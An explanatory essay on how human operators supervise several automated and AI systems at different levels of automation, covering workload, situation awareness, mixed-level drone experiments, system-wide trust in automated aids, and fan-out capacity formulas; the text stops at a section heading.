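# Managing Several AI Systems at Different Levels of Automation: Operator Workload, Interdependencies and Emergent Behaviour

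## What it means to supervise several AI systems at different levels of automation

Supervisory control is work in which a person, called the operator, sets goals, monitors and intervenes while machines carry out the task. The operator might be a drone controller, a pilot, or a programmer using several AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a code editor. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, has a large literature on operators, much of it about one person and one automated system. Many operators supervise several systems with different levels of automation. The level of automation is how much of a given task a system does without the operator, from offering options to acting without asking.

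Most of the evidence predates today's AI. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, uses "AI" to mean highly capable automation for perceptual and cognitive tasks, and so draws on some forty years of research into older automation. This is a reasonable starting point, but it assumes that people will respond to a language model's failures roughly as they respond to an autopilot's.

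In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an operator on the night shift in a company's computer security office supervises three systems. A firewall assistant proposes suspicious internet addresses to block and does nothing until she approves. A quarantine tool posts a warning when a laptop behaves as if infected, then disconnects it after sixty seconds unless she cancels. A mail filter deletes fraudulent messages and lists the deletions in an hourly report. If she leaves the desk for ten minutes, the firewall proposals pile up and the addresses stay unblocked. The quarantine tool disconnects the laptops it has flagged, whether or not they are infected, and any mistaken deletions by the mail filter go unnoticed until someone reads the report.

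*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists five roles, taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, that an operator goes through, usually in order: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the outcome. The night-shift operator has three of these cycles going at once, and they are not synchronised. She may be learning from last week's deletions while a laptop has twenty seconds left on its countdown.

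### Levels and stages

The best-known description of such arrangements is a ten-point scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviews how people control underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms from a distance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) reworked the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and Chen and colleagues reprint that version. In slightly plainer words, the scale is as follows.

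| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the operator decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator as necessary |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request |
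| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, and ignores the operator |

The systems on the night-shift desk run at levels 5, 6 and 7. Although levels 5 and 6 are adjacent, an operator who does nothing blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. Someone who has just spent an hour with the firewall assistant, where ignoring a doubtful proposal is the safe choice, could easily do the same with the quarantine tool and let a doubtful action go ahead.

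A single level of automation per system is also too coarse. Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each stage can have its own level. The firewall assistant is highly automated in the first two stages, since it sifts and ranks millions of connections without human involvement, and it requests approval only when there is an action to take. Levels can also differ between tasks. If the quarantine tool cuts off laptops on its own countdown but requests approval before disconnecting a server, because losing a server could halt the business, it operates at a different level for each.

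The level of automation for a given task can shift over time as needs dictate, as Endsley notes in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*. Engineers distinguish adaptable automation, in which the operator changes the level, from adaptive automation, in which the system does. The National Academies committee cites a 2021 review in which Gloria Calhoun found that adaptable designs generally did better on workload, task performance and preference, though the research base was limited. With adaptable designs, however, an operator may be too busy to change the level when it would help. Adaptive designs avoid this problem, but an operator supervising several of them may return from a break to find that the levels have changed.

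### Workload, situation awareness and being out of the loop

Most of the research on how automation affects operators relies on three concepts. One is workload, the demand a job puts on the operator's limited attention. Experimenters measure it through task performance, bodily signals such as heart rate, or operators' own reports.

The standard way of asking is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which dates from the 1980s. After a task the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, her own performance (with high numbers for failure), effort and frustration. In the full procedure she then looks at all fifteen possible pairs of these six and picks, from each pair, the one that contributed more to her load. The number of times she picks a scale becomes its weight *w*, between 0 and 5, and the overall score is a weighted average of the ratings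 *r*:

score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Suppose she rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 40, performance 30 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Her score is about 65. Many experimenters skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average, which for the same shift is about 48, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same procedure. When an operator supervises several systems, a single rating at the end of the shift also can't show which of them required the effort, or whether the load was steady or concentrated in one minute.

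Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. An operator with situation awareness of the quarantine tool would see that it has cut off six laptops, realise that all six belong to the payroll department, and foresee that nobody will get paid tomorrow. An operator can also have the facts on her screen without understanding what they mean or what will probably follow.

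An operator is out of the loop when they have lost track of an automated task and are therefore slow to notice or correct a fault. The National Academies committee gives three reasons for this. People monitor poorly when there is rarely anything to see, especially if they trust the machine; automated systems often give poor feedback about what they are doing; and people engage less with a task when they only watch it than when they do it.

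### What automating one system does to its operator

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central difficulty in 1983 as a set of ironies. The more advanced the automation, the more its owners depend on the human operator, who is left with the hard tasks that the designers could not automate. But the operator also practises less, so her manual skills fade. When she has to take over, her workload jumps from almost nothing to more than she can handle.

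Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved performance and lowered workload when the automation worked, but made performance worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The abstract of Mica Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* describes a related "automation conundrum", in which added autonomy and greater reliability lower the operator's situation awareness and make a successful takeover less likely. On this account, a better system fails less often but leaves the operator less ready for each failure.

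In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues (2008), summarised by Chen and colleagues, participants supervised a simulated process and answered messages while an automated aid diagnosed faults. The aid improved both the diagnoses and the handling of messages. It was occasionally wrong, however, and about half the participants followed it when it was. Those who had worked with the most automated version did worse when they had to return to manual control.

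The National Academies committee concluded that intermediate levels of automation give operators better situation awareness than full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem. It also reports an experiment by Kaber and Endsley (2004) in which the level of automation mainly affected situation awareness, while workload depended mainly on how much of the time the automation was on. If that holds, a designer who lowers a system's level of automation to keep the operator informed cannot predict her workload from that change alone.

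These results all concern a single system, but one of the committee's findings applies directly to supervising several. People automate a task largely so that they can do something else, so when the automation fails, their attention is usually on that other task. At the night-shift desk, the other task is supervising another automated system. While the operator attends to the firewall proposals, she falls out of the loop on the quarantine tool. She can't fix this by being more conscientious, because any extra attention she gives one system is taken from the other.

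Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, reviewed the 18 experiments behind the lumberjack effect and found that only four had used anyone other than students. In those four, the pattern mostly disappeared. Air traffic controllers, for example, showed no correlation between the level of automation and any of six measures, including their performance after a return to manual control. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. Situation awareness had a perfect positive rank correlation with the level of automation, although the lumberjack account would imply a negative one.

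This objection is serious, though weaker than it looks. The ranking method separates results only where the difference is statistically significant, so a zero may mean that a study was too small to detect a difference. Five studies are also very few. They do show that the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes largely from people with a few hours' training, and that the effect cannot be assumed to be the same size in professionals with years of training.

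### The dispute over levels

Other critics have attacked the idea of levels itself. The National Academies committee names Dekker and Woods (2002), the Defense Science Board (2012), which advises the Pentagon, and Bradshaw and colleagues (2013). These critics argued that the scales lack a scientific basis and are of little use, that they assume a fixed division of labour, and that they treat people and machines as interchangeable. The last criticism is the most fundamental. Handing work to a machine creates new work, such as watching the machine and working out what it is doing, but a scale that runs from "the person does it" to "the machine does it" implies that everything else stays the same.

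The committee contrasts this criticism with replies by David Kaber and Endsley, both from 2018. They argue that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and provide a systematic way to relate automation to situation awareness, workload and performance. They add that levels can change from moment to moment, and that designers have to decide who does what with or without a scale. The defenders have a fair point about interchangeability, at least for Parasuraman and colleagues, whose abstract states that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it.

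The committee, which Endsley chaired, went further and called the criticisms "refuted". That is too strong. Kaber's 2018 article appeared in a special issue of a human factors journal with replies from his colleagues, who were divided. Sheridan, who helped invent the scale, wrote that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective", according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Kaber summarised the other positions in a later talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019). Christopher Miller thought that dividing a complicated interaction into levels reveals some causes but loses details that a designer needs. Mary Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems. Endsley defended levels but wanted a model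 that included more factors.

Some practitioners have given up on levels too. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had begun with rigid, numbered levels for cockpit automation. After some experience, several of them dropped the scheme because pilots switch the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that don't fit a scale from low to high. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 oil-drilling workshop where the speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful and nobody said yes.

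The airline example is the most relevant here because a cockpit already contains several automated systems. A level of automation can describe one system doing one task, and it tells the operator what the system will do if she doesn't respond. It doesn't describe the whole set of systems she supervises. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* observes that a view based on levels keeps the focus on one person and one automated system. Jamieson and Skraaning ran into this limit when they helped to plan highly automated nuclear plants. They needed to know whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one agent that represents the rest, and they found no useful guidance in the research on levels.

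### The gap that the National Academies named

In 2022 the National Academies committee listed managing several AI systems, each possibly at a different level, as one of three main gaps in research on levels of automation. The Air Force had requested the review with a focus on military operations across land, sea, air, space and computer networks, but the committee noted that many of the research needs it identified apply elsewhere.

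Its Research Objective 6-3 is to determine how multiple systems affect operator performance and to develop effective methods for managing them. Under this objective, researchers should also consider the "cognitive overhead" of tracking and managing the systems, the interdependencies among them, and the emergent behaviours that result. The only work it cites is a 2018 article by John Lee, who had argued, in Kaber's summary, that designers should stop viewing automation as a single independent element and should analyse the network of agents around it, including their competition for resources.

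At the night-shift desk, cognitive overhead is the effort of keeping track of which systems wait for approval, what each has done since the operator last looked, and which one to check next. This effort doesn't itself block an address or catch a fraud, and is needed only because there are several systems. Two narrower questions follow from it. The first is whether one task's level of automation affects performance on another, which researchers call automation-level transference. The second is how many systems of one kind an operator can keep working acceptably, which they call fan-out.

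Systems are interdependent when what one does or senses changes what another does or needs. They don't have to exchange messages. If the quarantine tool disconnects a laptop, the traffic that the firewall assistant analyses changes, even if the two come from different companies and neither has any record of the other.

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that a group of interacting systems shows but that none of them shows when running alone. Jamieson and Skraaning, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, use the term more loosely, for the unpredictability of complex technology in general. That sense is too broad to be useful here, because a single machine with a wiring fault is also unpredictable.

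Suppose the quarantine tool cuts off a laptop and reconnects it after a clean scan. The laptop's programs, which have been waiting, all try to reach the internet at once. The firewall assistant classes the burst as an attack and proposes to block the addresses involved, and the operator reviews the evidence and approves. The programs now fail to connect and keep retrying, as programs on infected machines do, so the quarantine tool cuts the laptop off again. Each system has worked as its designers intended and the operator has made a defensible decision, but the laptop is caught in a cycle of disconnection and reconnection that testing either system alone would not have revealed.

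This differs from a fault that spreads, though people often confuse the two. Suppose the mail filter wrongly classes the payroll provider as a fraudster, and the quarantine tool, which takes the filter's list as input, disconnects everyone who has written to the provider. The damage spreads because one system depends on the other, but it begins as an ordinary error in the mail filter, which a test of the filter alone could have caught. Repairing the filter ends the trouble. The circling laptop involves no broken part, so someone has to change how the systems affect each other.

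Systems can also fail together because of a shared cause. If all three rely on the same vendor's list of dangerous addresses and the vendor publishes a bad update, all three may go wrong within a minute. The systems need not have influenced one another, and cutting every link between them would not stop the failures, though to the operator this will look like a chain reaction.

In principle, an investigator could tell the cases apart by running each system alone and by running them together with the links cut. This is seldom possible after a real accident. The causes can also combine. For example, the vendor's bad update might break only the mail filter, and the quarantine tool would then make errors because it relies on the filter's list.

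## Laboratory experiments on mixed automation levels and mixed reliability

Between 2008 and 2013, Gloria Calhoun, Heath Ruff and their colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory ran the most direct tests of automation-level transference from one task to another. They wanted to know how far to automate each task for an operator who would one day control several drones from one workstation. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises the series.

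### Two drone tasks, each at two levels

Participants worked in a simulation called ALOA (Adaptive Levels of Autonomy), in which an experimenter can set the automation level of each task separately. In a trial run, they rerouted either one drone or three, with the automation at one of three levels. They took longer when the level was high, because the automation was sometimes wrong and they spent time checking it.

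The main experiment, from 2009, used two tasks that always occurred together. Several times in each mission, requests arrived for new images, and the participant first allocated the requests among the drones and then rerouted the drones to carry them out. Each task had two levels of automation, which gave four combinations. At the low level the participant made more of the selections by hand, while at the high level the software did many of the steps.

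| | Rerouting at the low level | Rerouting at the high level |
|---|---|---|
| **Allocation at the low level** | Similar | Mixed |
| **Allocation at the high level** | Mixed | Similar |

This design separates the effect of mixing levels from the effect of automating more. The two "similar" cells together contain each task once at the low level and once at the high level, and so do the two "mixed" cells, so a difference between the two pairs' averages can't come from the total amount of automation.

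Suppose, with invented numbers, that rerouting takes 50 seconds when both tasks are at the low level, 30 seconds when both are at the high level, 54 seconds when only allocation is at the high level, and 36 seconds when only rerouting is. The average is then 40 seconds for similar levels and 45 for mixed ones, so mixing levels adds five seconds. Automating allocation slows rerouting down if rerouting is at the low level (from 50 to 54 seconds) but speeds it up if rerouting is at the high level (from 36 to 30). A designer would therefore have to set the level of one task before she could tell whether automating the other would help with it.

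In the experiment, participants completed both allocation and rerouting faster on average when the two tasks had similar levels of automation than when the levels were mixed. These levels also affected image analysis, the most frequent task. Ruff and Calhoun think that high automation of allocation and rerouting left participants more time to watch the mission and attend to images promptly. They report the direction of these effects but no times or effect sizes, so it is hard to judge whether the slowdown from mixing levels would matter to a working operator.

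The participants also reported fairly low workload, which the experimenters thought limited how far the results generalise. They expected a stronger effect in busier people, since automation can help more when time is short. In a 2011 follow-up, they made some tasks more frequent and others harder. Performance on several tasks was again better when the levels of automation were similar, and the experimenters concluded that mixed levels had led to mode errors.

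A mode error is an action that would be right if the system were in a different setting. The night-shift operator makes one if she ignores a doubtful quarantine warning the way she would ignore a doubtful firewall proposal. In the drone simulation, someone who has just done allocation by hand might expect to do rerouting by hand too, or might wait for help that isn't coming.

The argument that mixed levels cause mode errors rests partly on the finding that people performed better when the levels were similar. But mixed levels could also slow down people who know which level each task is at, because they have to switch between two ways of working. A clearer display of each task's level should reduce mode errors, but it would do little to reduce the delay from switching.

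In the follow-up, participants at the high level also tended to miss an error by the software after it had handled rerouting correctly for a series of trials. When the software was less reliable, participants did better at the low level, where they did more of the work themselves. Moving every task to the high level would therefore avoid mixing and gain speed, but operators would be worse at catching errors. Ruff and Calhoun point out that mixing levels carries a risk too. If a designer raises one task's level to relieve a busy operator, or lowers it to keep a complacent one alert, the change may do more harm than good by confusing the operator about which level applies to which task.

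A further experiment in 2011 varied the reliability of both tasks and made participants inspect each new route on the map, instead of only confirming its settings as before. Ruff and Calhoun report that one task's level of automation again influenced performance on others, but they don't mention whether similar levels were still an advantage. A study in 2012 added questionnaires on personality, attention and stress, and many of the measures were related to performance. But the relationships varied by task and level, and with so many comparisons and only 12 participants, some of them probably arose by chance.

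Ruff and Calhoun acknowledge that they tested sequential tasks, and only at levels that were far apart, so nobody knows whether two intermediate levels would confuse operators as much. They also had no agreed way to equate levels across different tasks. If the software offers three allocations for one task and three routes for another, both tasks have the same level on the ten-point scale. But an operator may be able to compare three allocations at a glance, while comparing three routes means studying a map. Experimenters therefore have to judge for themselves which levels are similar. Jamieson and Skraaning add that one of Calhoun's 2009 experiments used military personnel, but on tasks outside their expertise.

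The drone experiments mixed automation levels across two tasks, not across separate AI systems. Both tasks were in one simulation with one interface, and they always came in the same order. An operator who supervises three products from three vendors works with different screens and vocabularies, and in no fixed order. The experiments don't show whether this could make mode errors rarer, because she can use each product's appearance to remember how it behaves, or more common, because she has more conventions to remember.

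### Letting the level change

The same laboratory also studied automation levels that either the system (adaptive automation) or the operator (adaptable automation) can change during a mission. In principle, both approaches could help the operator when she is overloaded and keep her involved the rest of the time, so the designer would not have to choose one fixed level in advance as a compromise.

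Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list ways an adaptive system can determine when to step in. It can respond to events (such as an incoming attack), the operator's performance, her bodily signals, the predictions of a model of her thinking, or some combination of these. Each option has drawbacks. For example, a rule based on events works only if the designer anticipated the event, and it ignores how the operator is coping.

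The experiment tested a rule based on performance. In missions of about five minutes, participants identified targets seen from a drone, directed a ground robot when it stopped, answered radio messages, and watched a map for icons that moved. The map task served as the rule's trigger because people easily miss changes on a busy screen. In earlier work by Paula Durlach, people detected 79% of changes in an icon's position, but only 37% when something distracting happened on the display at the same time.

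The experimenters compared three conditions. Participants either identified all the drone's targets themselves, had an automatic target recogniser regardless of their performance (fixed automation), or had it only if they were missing too many changes on the map (adaptive automation). Both kinds of automation improved change detection and situation awareness and reduced workload compared with manual work. Adaptive automation improved change detection and reduced workload more than fixed automation did.

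Calhoun, Ruff and colleagues then tried adaptive automation in ALOA. The software tracked each participant's performance on five types of task and raised or lowered the automation level of one of them, image analysis. Participants did better on image analysis and other tasks than with a fixed level, and they preferred the adaptive version. But the level went up more often than it came down. According to Ruff and Calhoun, people tend to perform better at a high level because the automation is helping them, which made it harder to meet the criterion for lowering the level. The scheme was meant to keep operators involved, but it left them at the level where they were most likely to become complacent. In the next version, the experimenters made it easier for the level to fall than to rise. Participants then spent more time at lower levels and still analysed images faster and more accurately than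 with a fixed level.

However, participants might have improved simply because any change of level makes people more alert, whether or not it comes when they need it. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested this with 24 participants. The level of automation depended on performance for one group, while for the other it changed on a timer, at a rate taken from an earlier adaptive experiment. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

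This result is awkward for adaptive automation, because there is no point in measuring the operator's performance if a timer does as well. However, it is not conclusive. With 24 people, the experiment could have missed a real but modest difference. Neither group worked at a constant level of automation, so the experiment can't show that changes by the clock are better than no changes. The level also changed significantly more often in the adaptive group, so the groups differed in the number of changes as well as their timing. To fix this, the experimenters recommended a "yoked" design, in which each participant in the clock group is paired with someone in the adaptive group and receives the same changes at the same times. Only the person in the adaptive group would then have changes based on their own performance.

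Adaptable automation avoids the problem of measuring the operator, but the operator has to manage the automation levels. In a 2012 experiment that Ruff and Calhoun also describe, participants used the adaptive scheme in some trials and chose the level of automation for image analysis themselves in others. When they chose, they were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere on the display, perhaps because choosing levels kept them in the loop. They were also slightly slower at image analysis. This slowdown is a small example of the cognitive overhead that the National Academies committee worried about, and it came from managing the level of a single task. An operator with five adjustable systems would have at least five levels to manage.

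Highly extraverted participants tended to pick the highest level of automation, at which the software went ahead unless they vetoed it. Less extraverted participants tended to pick a medium level, at which it waited for their consent. Such preferences could cause trouble when operators work in shifts. If the evening operator sets the quarantine tool to act unless someone vetoes it, a night operator who normally has it wait for approval may inherit a setting she doesn't expect.

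Designers can try to reduce the effort of managing automation. The laboratory developed an interface called FLEX-IT that lets an operator move between flying a drone by hand and giving it a preset plan, called a play, with one spoken command. Between these extremes is a mode called the "noodle", in which the operator uses the stick and throttle to draw the drone's future path as a bendable line on the map. Drawing a path typically took less than a minute, and the experimenters estimated that it saved about 90% of the attention needed to fly the path by hand. Nineteen drone operators who saw a demonstration of FLEX-IT liked the concept, but their ratings are weak evidence of how well it would work in a busy mission.

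Better evidence comes from an experiment with a timeline display, which showed the schedules of four vehicles and their missions in a single window. Participants did better with it on all twelve types of task, and significantly better on eight. They also did better on tasks in other windows, which suggests that the timeline reduced the effort of tracking the vehicles and left more attention for other tasks.

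### One unreliable aid among reliable ones

Systems at the same level of automation can differ in how often they are right. Ideally, the operator would rely on each system according to its own record, a pattern psychologists call component-specific trust. With system-wide trust, she trusts or distrusts the group as a whole, so one system's errors lower her reliance on the others.

In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), David Keller and Stephen Rice examined whether people trust several aids as a single system or judge each one separately. Participants in a simulated drone flight watched two gauges, each with an automated aid that reported faults and that they could follow or ignore. Each aid was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, depending on the condition. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice describe a similar set-up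 in which 36 participants monitored the gauges while tracking a moving target. An unreliable aid reduced trust in the perfectly reliable aid next to it.

With only two gauges, the unreliable aid was half of the system, and a participant might reasonably have judged the whole system unreliable. Later experiments therefore added reliable aids. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used four gauges with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight gauges, at most one of which had an unreliable aid. Participants in both experiments still tended to treat the aids as a group.

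The effect survived with eight gauges, which suggests that people don't simply give every aid the average reliability of the group, and that one poor aid can have more influence than its share. If people did average, the effect should shrink as good aids are added. With one aid at 70% and the rest perfect, the average is 85% for two aids, 92.5% for four and 96.25% for eight, so an operator who averaged would hardly distrust the seven good aids in a group of eight.

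In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms spread distrust more than misses did (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016, *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*). A false alarm interrupts the operator and sends her to look for something that isn't there, which may explain the difference. At the night-shift desk, a quarantine tool that keeps disconnecting healthy laptops might therefore reduce the operator's trust in the mail filter more than a tool that sometimes overlooks an infection.

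Rice and colleagues also ran two online surveys, with 94 and 120 respondents in the United States. Some respondents imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or a drive in a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. Others imagined the same trip without the fault. Both groups then rated their trust in five devices, including the oxygen masks or the fuel light, on a scale from −3 to +3. The fault also lowered trust in the other devices, such as the autopilot, although respondents had learned nothing new about them.

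Whether respondents had imagined a fault accounted for 37% of the relevant variance in the first survey and 33% in the second (partial eta squared of 0.37 and 0.33). These effects look very large, but they overstate how much distrust spread to the other devices because they average over all five, including the one that failed. How negatively people said they feel when automated devices fail accounted for about a fifth of the differences between people in this spread. No other characteristic predicted it, including age, income and experience with automation. The respondents only imagined using the devices, and people with a job to do may behave differently.

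*Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) used a task closer to a real job. Participants supervised four simulated drones, each with software that classified targets as enemy or friendly. When one drone's software was inaccurate, participants rated the other three as less trustworthy, although those were always correct. They were also more likely to check the software's judgement, spent longer checking, and made less accurate decisions.

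System-wide trust thus wastes the operator's time as well as reducing accuracy. Suppose the mail filter wrongly deletes an invoice and the night-shift operator reacts by double-checking every proposal from the firewall assistant. The firewall assistant's record has not changed, but the extra checks add to her workload and leave her less attention for the mail filter, which does need checking.

### When operators tell the aids apart

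Some people do trust each automated subsystem separately. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews an experiment from the early 1990s in which John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could control each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation. When one subsystem sometimes failed, they lost trust in that subsystem but not in the other two.

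Lopez and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference from the gauge experiments. The first is the length of the experiments. Lee and Moray's participants, and those in a third study that found separate trust, returned over several days, whereas most experiments on system-wide trust last about an hour. The second is what they call decisional freedom. An operator with a hard main task and little time may have no real choice but to rely on all of the automation, whereas one who can take over any subsystem at any time can learn what each does well.

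The two explanations lead to different predictions for professionals. If time matters more, an operator who has used the same systems for a year should be able to tell them apart, and the laboratory results exaggerate the problem. If freedom matters more, a year's experience may not help her on a very busy night. Experimenters have not yet directly tested whether long exposure changes how much people trust each system.

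Experimenters have mostly tried to reduce system-wide trust by making the aids easier to tell apart. Geels and colleagues gave participants information and feedback about the aids, which improved overall performance but left trust largely system-wide. When Walliser and colleagues gave feedback on each drone's performance, participants no longer trusted all four drones equally, but the unreliable drone still lowered trust in the others. In a 2018 experiment by Melissa Kluck and colleagues, half the participants supervised drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. These participants presumably noticed the differences, but their trust was still system-wide.

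Lopez and colleagues tried giving the systems separate identities. In their simulated smart home, 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through voice assistants. Half of the students had a single assistant for all four rooms, and the other half had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. All the rooms worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48, the living room failed 40% of the time, while the others still worked perfectly. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each block of trials.

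| Mean trust (0–100) | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room, which became unreliable | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell only for the living room, and the small declines elsewhere were not significant. Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices encouraged component-specific trust. The single-voice group is harder to interpret because their trust in the good rooms rose, the opposite of what happened in the gauge and drone experiments. Lopez and colleagues take this change as a sign of system-wide trust. Perhaps the good rooms looked better next to a bad one. The students may also have been learning, since they initially rated their trust below 50 for rooms that never failed, and more practice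 could have brought it closer to the rooms' actual reliability.

On that reading, the students with one voice judged the good rooms more accurately. The problem that separate voices were meant to solve, a bad system lowering opinions of good ones, never appeared in the single-voice condition, so the experiment can't show that separate voices solve it. The number of voices also didn't significantly affect how students used the assistants. Both groups relied less on the living room's automation after it began to fail. Separate voices are still an interesting idea and simple to implement, but the evidence so far is a change in ratings on an easy task without time pressure.

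System-wide trust can also be rational. In these experiments the aids failed independently, so an error by one was not evidence about the others. Real systems often have something in common. If three AI agents run on the same language model, for example, a strange mistake by one is a good reason to check the other two. Lopez and colleagues note that designers may want system-wide trust in a plant that is safe only when all its subsystems work. The same could be true of robot swarms, in which each machine adjusts its behaviour to its nearest neighbours, so a damaged robot can affect the healthy ones around it. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) examined system-wide trust in that setting.

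Researchers have also begun to study groups that include AI and several people. *From Parts to Whole* (2025) looks at how trust in individual members shapes trust in the whole group, but this work does not yet replicate the gauge or drone results with today's AI agents. In the older experiments, the experimenters set each aid's error rate, and participants could learn it by counting errors. An AI agent may be excellent at one kind of request and poor at another, and its reliability may change when the vendor updates the model. To trust each agent correctly, the operator would have to learn what it is good at and notice when that changes.

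The gauge experiments also did not test an error-prone aid that acts before the operator can check it alongside aids that she can check first. Their aids made recommendations, so a participant who had lost trust could check before following one. At the night-shift desk, the operator can do this with the firewall assistant and, if she is quick, with the quarantine tool. The mail filter, however, deletes first and reports afterwards. If its errors make her distrustful, she can inspect the deletions later or switch it off, but any extra checking she does beforehand will be on the other two systems, which may not need it.

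## How many systems one operator can handle: the drone capacity experiments

An operator's attention limits how many systems she can supervise. Drone researchers have tried to calculate this limit from two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a system performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must attend to the system each time it needs attention.

### Fan-out and waiting time

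Suppose a drone can fly for 180 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 20 seconds. While the operator leaves it alone, she has time to help nine others of the same kind for 20 seconds each, so she can supervise ten in all. The general formula, which Olsen and Wood proposed for ground robots in 2003, is:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

According to *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007), the formula assumes that vehicles request help one at a time and get it immediately, that the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs her, and that she always picks the vehicle that needs her. Real operators can't sustain this, so some vehicles wait.

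Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, divide the waiting into three kinds. Interaction waiting time passes while the operator works out what to do about a vehicle and sends the command. Queue waiting time (WTQ) passes while she is busy with another vehicle. Situation awareness waiting time (WTSA) passes because she hasn't noticed that the vehicle needs her. The first kind is already part of IT, so the revised formula adds only the other two:

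fan-out = NT / (IT + ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA) + 1

The sums include every wait in a queue and every lapse in the operator's awareness. If each drone in the example spends 10 seconds of every cycle in the queue and another 30 seconds waiting for the operator to notice it, the fan-out falls from 10 to 4 (180/60 + 1).

Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone could control. The formula is also circular, because it calculates the number of vehicles using queue waiting time, which itself depends on the number of vehicles. A single drone, for example, never has to wait for another. Waiting times from an experiment with four drones are therefore a poor guide to what would happen with ten.

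### A mixed set of systems

Fan-out applies to systems of one kind, but it extends easily to a mixed set. Each system takes up a share IT/(IT + NT) of the operator's time, which is 1 divided by its fan-out. The shares of all her systems must sum to less than 1. In this invented example, an operator has eight systems of three kinds:

| System | IT | NT | Fan-out | Share of her time | Number | Total |
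|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 s | 60 s | 3 | 33% | 1 | 33% |
| B | 20 s | 180 s | 10 | 10% | 3 | 30% |
| C | 60 s | 1,140 s | 20 | 5% | 4 | 20% |

The eight systems fill 83% of her time, which she can manage if switching between them takes no time. If she needs ten seconds to remember what a system was doing each time she turns to it, the interaction times become 40, 30 and 70 seconds, and the total rises to 106%. The three B systems account for more than half of the increase, because ten seconds is a large addition to their short interactions. If a designer automated system B further so that it needed only brief approvals, the operator would save less time than the interaction times suggest.

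The ten-second figure for reorientation is a guess, because Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure it but couldn't separate it from the rest of the interaction. Their software recorded which drone a participant was working on but could not detect when the participant had understood the drone's situation.

Even 83% is probably too much. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. This may be because requests wait longer as the operator gets busier. In the simplest model from queueing theory, where requests arrive at random, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average length of an interaction, where ρ is the fraction of time the operator is busy. The average wait is therefore one interaction at 50%, 2.3 at 70%, and 5 at 83%. The formula overstates the delay for only eight systems, because a system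 that is already waiting sends no further requests, but waits still become long well before the operator runs out of time. To get below 70%, she would have to give up, for example, one B and one C.

### Four drones and four kinds of decision support

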